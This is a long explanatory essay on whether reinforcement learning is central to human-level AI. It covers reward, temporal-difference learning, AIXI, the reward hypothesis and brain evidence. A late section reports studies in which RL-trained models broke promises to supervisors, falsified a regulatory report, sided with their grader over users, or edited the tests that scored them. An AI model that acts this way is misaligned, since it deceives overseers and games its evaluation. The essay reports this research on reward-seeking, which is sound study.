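# Whether Reinforcement Learning Is Central to Human-Level Artificial Intelligence

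## What the claim says and the ideas needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns which actions to take from numerical rewards it receives after acting. The agent tries different actions and shifts towards behaviour that has brought higher rewards, without being shown the right action. Programs that learned largely in this way have beaten the best human Go players, and AI companies now use RL in the later stages of training language models.

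Some researchers hold that RL is central to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work people do. Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on RL, called it "a key technology" for that purpose in an interview in the early 2010s. The fullest version of the claim is that the way to human-level AI is to combine RL with layered perception, layered action and relational descriptions. Layered perception turns raw input, such as the pixels of an image, into features, with each layer building on the one below. Layered action lets the agent choose among multi-step skills, such as opening a door, as well as single movements. Relational descriptions represent a situation by its objects and the relations between them, as in "the cup is on the table", so that what the agent learns about one cup can carry over to another.

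### How strong a claim

Supporters and critics can easily misunderstand one another because "central" has several possible meanings. The strongest is that RL is sufficient, meaning that an agent given a rich environment, a reward and enough experience will develop every other ability, including perception and language, because those abilities help it earn reward. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues, takes roughly this position. The four-part claim is a little weaker, since it specifies in advance some structures that the agent would have to develop for itself under the strongest version. A system that reached broad human competence from reward, without a large store of human text or examples, would show that RL is sufficient. Failures are harder to interpret. An agent that falls short after a month of training might have succeeded after a century, so a failure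 is strong evidence against sufficiency only if performance has levelled off or the agent would still need more experience than could realistically be supplied.

The claim that RL is necessary is a separate one, and it could be true even if RL achieved very little by itself. A single human-level system that had never been trained on reward would refute it. The widespread use of RL in current models does not establish that it is necessary, because developers may choose it where another method would also have worked. Supporters would have to show that prediction and imitation cannot produce some ability at any scale. This can rarely be shown by experiment, so the case for necessity relies heavily on theoretical arguments.

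On the modest reading, RL is one important ingredient among several, and ordinary experiments are a good way to test this. Researchers can train the same system with and without RL on the same computing budget and measure the difference. They can also replace RL with another method, such as further training on good examples, and see whether the gain remains. The results show how much RL contributes, which may be a lot for mathematics but only a little for conversation.

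### What "human-level" means

All of these readings depend on a target, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), that people define differently. *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes a 1997 definition of AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", which matches an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms all skilled people at them. Other definitions are based on economic results rather than abilities, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. METR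 uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months.

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to make the standard measurable. Their benchmark is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide it into ten abilities, derived from a psychometric theory of human intelligence, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. Alexander Kruel, who interviewed researchers about AI risk between 2011 and 2013, narrowed the question. He first asked about "human-level" machine intelligence. In his last set of questions, reproduced in Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), he asked about AI roughly as good as humans, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics,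 engineering and programming.

The choice of target affects how important RL looks. In months-long projects, success may show only at the end. RL addresses this kind of problem, but it is also the hardest kind for RL to solve. If a test scores long-term memory separately, it becomes relevant whether a system keeps learning after training. If physical work does not count, motor skill matters much less than it would for a household robot. Evidence about one target may not apply to another.

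### The agent, its environment and its reward

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the basic set-up as a loop. At each step the agent receives some indication of the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a reward. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units and moves to state 15. Its next action loses it 4 units and returns it to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but receives 5 units and moves to state 44. The agent has to learn even though the same action in the same state can have different results.

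The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines it by five elements: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single video frame of a ball game would not meet this condition if used as the state, because it does not show which way the ball is moving.

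The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be seen as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Its value can change which action is best. They give an example of a small environment with three possible opening actions. An agent that counts only the next five steps should take the first. With γ = 0.9 and no limit on the horizon, the second is best, with a discounted total of 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should take the third. The environment's rewards are the same in all three cases, so "maximise reward" does not fully specify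 a goal until someone also decides how to weigh the future.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. A value function V(s) estimates the return to expect from state s. Reward and value can come apart: a chess move may win nothing at once and still lead to a position of high value. If the agent knew all the transition probabilities, it could compute the best achievable values, V*, from this equation:

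V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′)]

In words, the value of a state equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the states that action may lead to, each weighted by its probability. RL is mainly about agents that do not know these probabilities and have to learn from experience.

### Why distant rewards are slow to teach

One way to learn values from experience is the temporal-difference method, for which Sutton (1988) provided the first formal results. The learner does not wait for the final outcome. It corrects each estimate with the help of the estimate that comes next:

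V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received, s′ is the state it has entered, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much the estimate changes. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

Suppose an agent always walks through a corridor of three states from start to finish. Its only reward is 1, which it earns on leaving the last state, when the walk ends. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first pass, the agent gets no reward for leaving the first and middle states, and the states it enters still have an estimated value of 0, so neither estimate changes. Leaving the last state brings the reward, and that state's value becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second pass, the middle state's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 because the next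 state now has a value of 0.5, and the last state's value rises to 0.75. The first state's value begins to change only on the third pass.

| Passes completed | First state | Middle state | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect spreads back one state per pass. The last state gets halfway to its true value on the first pass, while the first state takes five passes to get halfway. In a corridor of a hundred states, the first state's value would not change until the hundredth pass and would reach its halfway point on the 199th. Its true value at γ = 0.9 would be only about 0.00003, which is easy to lose in noise. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this one-step rule converges to the right values if the policy stays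 fixed and α shrinks at a suitable rate, but they describe such guarantees in general as "reassuring, but useless in practical terms".

A partial remedy is for the agent to keep a fading record of the states it has recently visited and update all of them when a reward arrives. In its most far-reaching form, this brings the three values to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after a single pass. The corridor offers no choices, but in a real task the agent will have taken many actions before the reward came, some useful and some not, and this method credits all of them. Working out which actions deserved the credit takes many repetitions. This difficulty is called temporal credit assignment, and Kaelbling and colleagues call it the biggest problem facing an RL agent.

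The agent also has to find the reward. Suppose each state has two doors and the wrong one ends the walk. An agent that chooses at random gets through three states one time in eight, and through twenty states about one time in a million. Until it succeeds, it has nothing to learn from. Once it succeeds, it faces a trade-off between repeating what worked (exploitation) and trying something that might work better (exploration). For these reasons, much of the argument over RL concerns sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

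The other parts of the four-part claim largely address these difficulties. If one learned skill carries the agent through twenty states, credit for the reward has to pass back through one step instead of twenty. The theory for simple cases also assumes, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, that a program can list every state and store it in memory, which is infeasible for camera images. Layered perception lets the agent use its estimate for one image on similar images. Descriptions by objects and relations, a theme of Leslie Kaelbling's research, let it do the same for situations that look different but have the same structure.

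### A problem or a family of methods

*Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021) observes that people commonly use "reinforcement learning" for a family of algorithms, although others define it as a kind of learning problem. Kaelbling and colleagues prefer the second usage. Researchers still disagree over the definition. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (Godin, 2026) defends applying the label to deep hedging, a technique from finance that trains a neural network on simulated price paths to limit the losses on a hedged position. Some of Godin's peers had objected that the network receives feedback only at the end of each path, and that the method lacks a value function, temporal-difference updates and deliberate exploration.

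Godin accepts the description but rejects the conclusion. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines RL by the problem it addresses. It counts REINFORCE as RL, even though that method has no value function and uses the total return from a whole episode to adjust the policy directly. This reply seems right about feedback and value functions, but exploration is harder to reconcile with it. The trades in deep hedging generally do not affect prices, so the program can calculate how a different trade would have turned out without trying it. Kaelbling and colleagues include trial and error in their definition of RL, and by that standard deep hedging is at best a borderline case.

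The RL problem is extremely general. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out that even sorting items into classes fits the framework, if an agent has one action for each class and a reward that depends on whether it chose correctly. If "RL" means the problem, the claim that human-level AI requires RL is almost trivial, since nearly any system that pursues goals competently is doing well at some RL problem. The claim that RL is sufficient also has little content, because it names a problem that an intelligent system would solve but gives no method for solving it. If "RL" means a family of methods, both claims have content and could turn out false. The blog post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* uses the term in this narrower sense when it predicts that powerful future AI will consist of RL agents, meaning a class of algorithms closer to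 MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than to language models.

### Learning without reward

RL differs from other kinds of learning in how little information its feedback provides. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), following an analysis by Littman, describes that feedback as sampled, evaluative and sequential. It is sampled because the agent learns only about the situations it reaches. It is evaluative because the reward measures how well the agent did without showing what would have been better. It is sequential because the consequences of an action may arrive much later. Supervised learning is easier because a person supplies the right answer with each example, such as the label "cat" with a photograph.

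Imitation applies supervised learning to behaviour, where the examples are situations and the right answers are whatever a demonstrator did in them. The learner doesn't have to search for reward, but it depends on its demonstrator. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) places imitation and RL at two ends of a continuum for systems that learn from recorded data. Nearer the RL end, a learner can combine parts of two recorded routes to find a shorter route than any recorded. Jeen also observes that RL has far exceeded human ability in domains where a computer can easily simulate new experience, but that many problems society would like to solve don't allow this.

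In self-supervised learning, the learner predicts some parts of the data from other parts. The correct answers are already in the data, so it needs neither reward nor human labels. Sutton noted this advantage in 1988, writing that training examples for prediction come directly from the stream of ordinary sensory input, so "no special supervisor or teacher is required". The temporal-difference rule is related to self-supervised learning, since it also trains a prediction on what comes next. The agent in the corridor only made predictions. For reward to shape its behaviour, it would have had to use its values to choose between actions.

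The most important use of self-supervised learning so far is pretraining language models. Developers collect a very large amount of text and train a neural network to predict, at each point, the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. To predict well across so much text, the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of the reasoning that people have written down. It gets a correction at every word, whereas an RL agent may get only one number at the end of a long episode. The resulting model continues text plausibly, and developers then train it further, often with RL.

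An RL agent that starts from a pretrained model does not have to try actions at random, because much of what it would try first is already sensible. Ding expects such prior knowledge to help agents explore more sensibly, learn from less experience and generalise better. Ding adds that for planning with a world model (a learned predictor of what will follow from an action), the model must be accurate and must not take too much computation to run. If an agent that starts from a pretrained model succeeds, both prediction and reward have contributed, so its success alone cannot show that RL is sufficient.

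## The arguments that reward drives all intelligence, and the objections

The best-known argument that reward is sufficient comes from four RL researchers at DeepMind. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, set out to explain why animals and people have so many different abilities, and they explain all of them in the same way: each ability helps its owner to obtain reward. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

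1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals.
2. A single number, received at each step, can represent a very wide range of goals.
3. In a rich environment, an agent cannot earn much of almost any reward unless it can perceive, remember, plan, communicate and deal with other agents.
4. An agent that succeeds in maximising one simple reward in such an environment will therefore have these abilities, and will have them because they serve the reward.

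"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, control its paws, choose and remember hiding places, and bluff rivals that might steal its nuts. Even a trivial reward can require many abilities. An agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

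Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one ability after another. Researchers usually study perception as a labelling task, in which mistaking a crocodile for a log counts the same as any other error. For an animal, the harm from that error depends on whether it is walking or swimming, and turning its head to check takes time. A reward-maximising agent has to weigh all of this. Language increases reward because an agent that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can give a command gets others to fetch things. Other agents are part of the environment, so an agent that can anticipate and influence them will usually get more reward.

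The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the paper supports with examples but no proof or new experiment. An agent needs a particular ability only if it has no easier way to earn its reward. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may never need to persuade anyone if it finds a large enough quarry.

### A hypothesis about behaviour and a conjecture about learning

The paper makes two claims of different strength. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This concerns agents that already maximise reward well, whether evolution, a programmer or an undiscovered algorithm produced them. Its conjecture is that sufficiently powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments would reach general intelligence in practice.

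The difference matters because the best behaviour may be very hard to find, as it was in the walk through twenty states with two doors each. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that learning will be sample-efficient, and they accept that it will fail in some environments. Their hypothesis could therefore be true even if RL methods were hopeless, and only the conjecture implies that those methods are sufficient. The evidence they had for the conjecture in 2021 came from board games, Atari games and a robot arm that learned to grasp objects, all of which they describe as far narrower than natural environments. Silver and Sutton later built a research programme on the same idea in their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience".

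Silver and colleagues also argue that the alternatives to reward fall short, which is a step towards arguing that reward is necessary. Imitation limits a system to what people already do. A fixed dataset is similarly limited, since a record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. In *Position*, Han et al. (2025) go further and argue that general intelligence requires pretraining on reward, although their proposed system also has a trained retrieval system and a large external memory.

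The argument about prediction is weaker than it looks, because a planning program can search a world model for a route to a goal that someone has typed in, without ever having been trained with reward. Supporters could reply that the typed-in goal is itself a reward. That would make the claim true only if "RL" means the problem rather than the methods, and in that sense the claim is nearly trivial.

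### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, gave the idea of a perfect reward maximiser a mathematical form in 2000 and developed it in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). His agent, AIXI, starts with no knowledge of its environment except that some computer program generates it. Let aₖ be the agent's action at step k, and let xₖ be what it receives in return: an observation together with a reward rₖ. If the agent's life ends at step m, AIXI chooses

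aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{xₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · M(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where

M(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs x₁…xₘ when given a₁…aₘ

The braces show what each operation ranges over, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the end, where each program q is one guess about how the environment works. Shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI learns by dropping from the sum any program that would have produced something other than what the agent has already seen. The middle of the formula adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maximums then work backwards from the last step, averaging over what the environment might do and assuming that the agent will choose its best action each time.

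No computer can carry this out. There are infinitely many programs, some of them run forever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which ones will. Hutter also described a computable version that uses only programs up to a length l and runs each for a time t. Its computing time per step grows in proportion to t × 2^l, and 2^l is about 10³⁰ when l is 100 bits.

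AIXI therefore supports the hypothesis much more than the conjecture. It defines precisely what maximising reward means in any computable environment, using a single rule for all of them. But it succeeds by trying every possible explanation, so it doesn't need layers of perception, reusable skills or concepts of objects. Animals and real machines need these because they can't try everything. Silver and colleagues make a related distinction when they call such universal frameworks "theoretical but incomputable" and define their own problem for agents with limited memory and time.

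Even as an ideal, AIXI depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, which determines how long each program is. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice can make the agent start out so confident that any change in its behaviour will lead to zero reward forever that it never tries anything else.

### Whether the thesis can be tested

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He mainly objects that it is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures how far an agent has achieved them, then good reward maximisers are intelligent by definition. He compares this to the student doctor in a Molière play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

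The charge applies to the first premise but not the third, because no definition guarantees that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles will learn to talk. Silver and colleagues expect many different simple rewards to produce similar abilities in the same rich environment. Researchers could test this by training agents on unrelated rewards and comparing what they can do. But the paper gives no measure of how rich the environment must be, or how powerful the learner. Until someone supplies one, a defender can blame any failure on a poor environment or a weak agent.

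Roitblat also objects that reward can only select from options that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver and colleagues cite, started with the rules, the set of possible moves and a method for searching ahead, all supplied by its designers. That is a good reason not to treat AlphaZero as proof that reward alone is enough. But the objection is too strong as a general limit on RL, because a small set of basic actions can combine into behaviour that no designer foresaw. An agent that can type can in principle write any book, and AlphaZero found new opening sequences made up of moves that were already available to it.

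Another objection is that an agent may be able to maximise a reward without developing the abilities the reward was meant to produce. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It would need language to predict mess from conversation, and social skill to encourage children to make less of it. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) points out that the robot could also keep the kitchen permanently clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person has to add constraints, and in Glukhov's view the intelligence then comes partly from that person. Silver and colleagues could answer that they never promised a safe robot, and that a machine able to defeat a household would still be intelligent. The example nonetheless weakens the claim that maximising cleanliness must produce social skill, since the robot could earn the reward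 without any.

### Whether this is behaviourism again

Glukhov sees the paper as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. These correspond closely to the states, actions and rewards of RL. Silver and colleagues reply that an RL agent, unlike the subject of a behaviourist theory, can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, accepted that organisms have internal states and denied only that these states were the main explanation of behaviour.

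The hypothesis that reward drives all intelligence deliberately leaves open what happens inside the agent, much as Skinner did. But the field it comes from, RL, is largely about how an agent estimates value, what it remembers and whether it plans. An agent with a world model can choose an action that has never earned it a reward because it predicts that the action will lead to one. A theory in which reward only strengthens past responses has difficulty explaining this.

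Roitblat recalls Noam Chomsky's 1959 criticism of Skinner. In Skinner's account, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" does so because that word was rewarded in the past when some feature of the painting was present. Chomsky replied that the person might equally have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and that Skinner could have invented a past reward for each remark. Glukhov finds the same weakness in reward-based accounts of human careers. The typical innovator can expect little or no personal gain, but a theorist can explain anyone's career by adding "personal fulfilment" to the reward. This is a serious problem for the claim that reward explains human intelligence, because nobody has a list of the rewards a person has received. It is less serious for artificial agents, whose designers choose the reward and can record every instance of it.

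### Several goals and one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward may drive intelligence but deny that a single number is an adequate reward. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, and a self-driving car has to balance speed, energy and safety. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of such objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't pick out every reasonable compromise.

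A small example shows why. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, which score as follows on speed and safety:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

The owner wants neither score to be very low and so prefers the balanced policy. If the designer's weights add up to 1, the balanced policy scores exactly 4. The reckless policy scores 5 or more when speed has a weight of at least a half, and otherwise the timid policy does, so no weighted sum makes the balanced policy the best.

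The designer can avoid this problem by not using a weighted sum. A reward equal to the lower of the two totals, given at the end of the day, gives the balanced policy 4 and the others 0. This reward is still a single number, although the agent may now need to track both totals to know how it is doing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes a similar point about biology, that having many drives does not by itself refute the single-number view, because a fixed rule can combine them and the state can include whatever changes their relative importance. Its objection is about the form a drive takes, such as a minimum to satisfy instead of a quantity to maximise.

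No single number can represent the preferences of someone who puts safety absolutely first and considers speed only to break ties, if both qualities vary continuously. But if the number of possible outcomes is finite, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a more practical argument. An agent that has only ever seen the combined number has no basis for adjusting when its owner begins to care more about safety, while one that receives the two scores separately can learn about both all along and switch at once. They agree that knowledge, learning and imitation could arise from a single reward, and that an agent might develop several internal rewards of its own, as animals did through evolution. But they think designers would do better to build in several objectives from the start, partly because pursuing one number without limit is dangerous.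 *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees with them about the complexity of human motives but warns that rewards made up of more than one number are hard to design. At this point the dispute is mostly about good engineering rather than whether reward is sufficient in principle.

### Goals that no Markov reward can express

The second premise draws on an older idea of Sutton's, the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum over time of a single number, the reward. The hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, whereas "Reward is enough" is about which abilities arise when an agent pursues reward. Many RL researchers have taken the hypothesis for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas.

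Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that the most common kind of reward, Markov reward, cannot express every task. A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on what happened earlier. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. For example, an agent might walk through room 1 and then room 2, each with a red and a blue button, and have to press red in one room and blue in the other, in either order.

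Any Markov reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each button in each room. The totals for "red, then blue" and "blue, then red" together include each number once, and so do the totals for "red, then red" and "blue, then blue". The two sums are therefore equal, so the two good policies can't both score higher than the two bad ones. Discounting the second room doesn't change this, since it shrinks the same two numbers in both sums.

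A similar problem affects the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, if the state is only the agent's position. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, defining each task as a set of acceptable policies. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They gave an efficient method for finding a reward when one exists, and also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. This last result matters more than the others for general agents, because a designer who does not know which environment the agent will be in may be unable to write the reward in advance.

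The two-button problem disappears if the state includes the colour of the first button, because the reward in room 2 can then be 1 for the other colour and 0 for the same one. The proof shows that whether a reward can express a goal depends on how the state is described, and a poor description can make a simple goal impossible to express.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what the agent sees and does, including gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

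- **Completeness**: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity**: preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence**: mixing the same third possibility into both options, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity**: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference**: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, and never reverses it.

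When all five conditions hold, the value of a history is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is the first step and h is everything after it. This is the familiar formula, except that the discount γ may differ from step to step. The two-button task violates the last condition, because the better choice in room 2 is blue if red was pressed first and red if blue was.

Ordinary goals can violate independence too. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping expected damage to at most 1. Fast driving earns 10 with expected damage of 2, and slow driving earns 5 with none, so the firm has to choose slow driving. Now suppose that a fair coin toss decides each day whether the taxi stays in the garage. Fast driving then earns 5 on average with expected damage of 1, which is within the limit, while slow driving earns only 2.5. The firm now prefers fast driving, although the chance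 of staying in the garage is the same for both options. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with limits of this kind do not always fit their account of a rational goal. Firms and governments often set such limits, and one can read the result either as a fault in these goals or as a limit on what reward can express.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. None of these proofs shows that a reward-trained agent must lack some ability. An agent might learn language or planning while pursuing a goal that is easy to state, even if other goals are hard to state.

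### The evidence from brains

Several researchers have cited evidence from the brain to support this view, including Itamar Arel, who proposed an architecture that combines layered perception with RL. The main evidence is Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey received juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired in a burst. After a light or sound had regularly come before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

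In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this matches the error in the temporal-difference rule: the reward plus the new estimate, minus the old one. Let the juice be worth 1 and ignore discounting:

| Event | Reward | New estimate | Old estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Signal that predicts juice | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Expected juice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
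| Expected juice fails to come | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

This result was remarkable because researchers had developed the equation for machine learning. It remains the best reason to think that animals do something like RL. Vamplew and colleagues stress that dopamine carries the error rather than the reward itself, and that the value the brain places on food or water changes with hunger and thirst.

Later findings have complicated even the error account. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which individual dopamine neurons carried different errors, each tied to particular features of the situation. In the simple theory, they all broadcast the same number. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues measured dopamine in mice and argued that its release better fits a process in which the animal looks back from a meaningful event to find its cause,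 instead of predicting forward from each signal. Both challenges still leave reward a role in learning, but they make it harder to treat the dopamine system as a copy of the textbook algorithm.

Even if the original account were entirely right, it would show only that animals learn some things from reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. When food appeared at the end on the eleventh day, the rats almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They had apparently learned the layout without reward, and the food then gave them a reason to use it. Supporters could reply that exploring was itself rewarding, but then it would be hard to name any learning that did not count as reward-driven.

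Animals also know things that they never learned. Silver and colleagues mention the newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They suggest that evolution supplied this knowledge by maximising reproductive success, which they regard as another possible reward. If evolution counts, then a reward-driven process has already produced human-level intelligence. But that process worked on whole populations over an immense span of time, so it is weak evidence about what one agent could learn from reward in a practical amount of training. The dopamine evidence concerns learning within a lifetime, so neither kind of evidence can substitute for the other.

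Within a lifetime, the brain may use several teaching signals. Vamplew and colleagues describe a model by Steven Byrnes with three kinds of dopamine signal: one for errors about basic goals, one for errors in carrying out movements, and one that works like the corrections in supervised learning. If the same reward trained both perception and action, an animal could reduce its distress at a predator by learning not to see it. A signal based on accurate prediction suits perception better, because perception needs to be accurate even when what is there is unpleasant. Separate signals also help when one event should have opposite effects on different behaviours. After a poor performance, for example, a violinist should become less likely to repeat the same finger movements but more inclined to practise.

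Silver and colleagues reply that an effective agent may use additional signals, such as predictions of what it will observe, as long as they ultimately help it earn more reward. This is a reasonable description of many RL systems, but it makes the title's claim much less striking, because the agent might learn mostly from prediction and correction even though reward would set its final aim.

### Whether systems trained on reward come to pursue it

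An agent trained with reward does not necessarily seek reward. Training uses reward to adjust the agent's parameters so that some actions become more likely, which does not require the agent to have a concept of reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Language models differ because their training text includes descriptions of how models are trained, so they can infer that they are being scored.

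*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether such models act on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs during training. A model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The test therefore had to make the two aims lead to different behaviour.

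They did this by changing the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never showed a model following either preference. If both copies then write code in the style they believe the grader likes, the grader's wishes are guiding them. The authorities had to conflict because, in early trials that described only one, models assumed that the others would want the same thing, and the researchers could not tell whom the models were trying to please.

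The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a single RL run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

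The most striking numbers came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

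The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn a good score. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it had not simply become less honest.

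Two other models also became more sensitive to the grader after Redwood Research trained them with RL until they cheated by editing the tests that scored them. On one coding preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues studied only one production RL run, and mostly short programming tasks. On two of their four main coding tests, the rise during o3's training was small or uncertain. Training on invented documents may also change a model in ways they did not check. Still, the comparison between early and late versions is good evidence that RL can make a model give more weight to its grader, at least in settings that resemble its training.

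It is less clear why the model seeks the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to a desire for reward are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Models with different motives might behave alike while they are being graded but differently when they are not.

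## Layered perception, and whether reward or prediction teaches it

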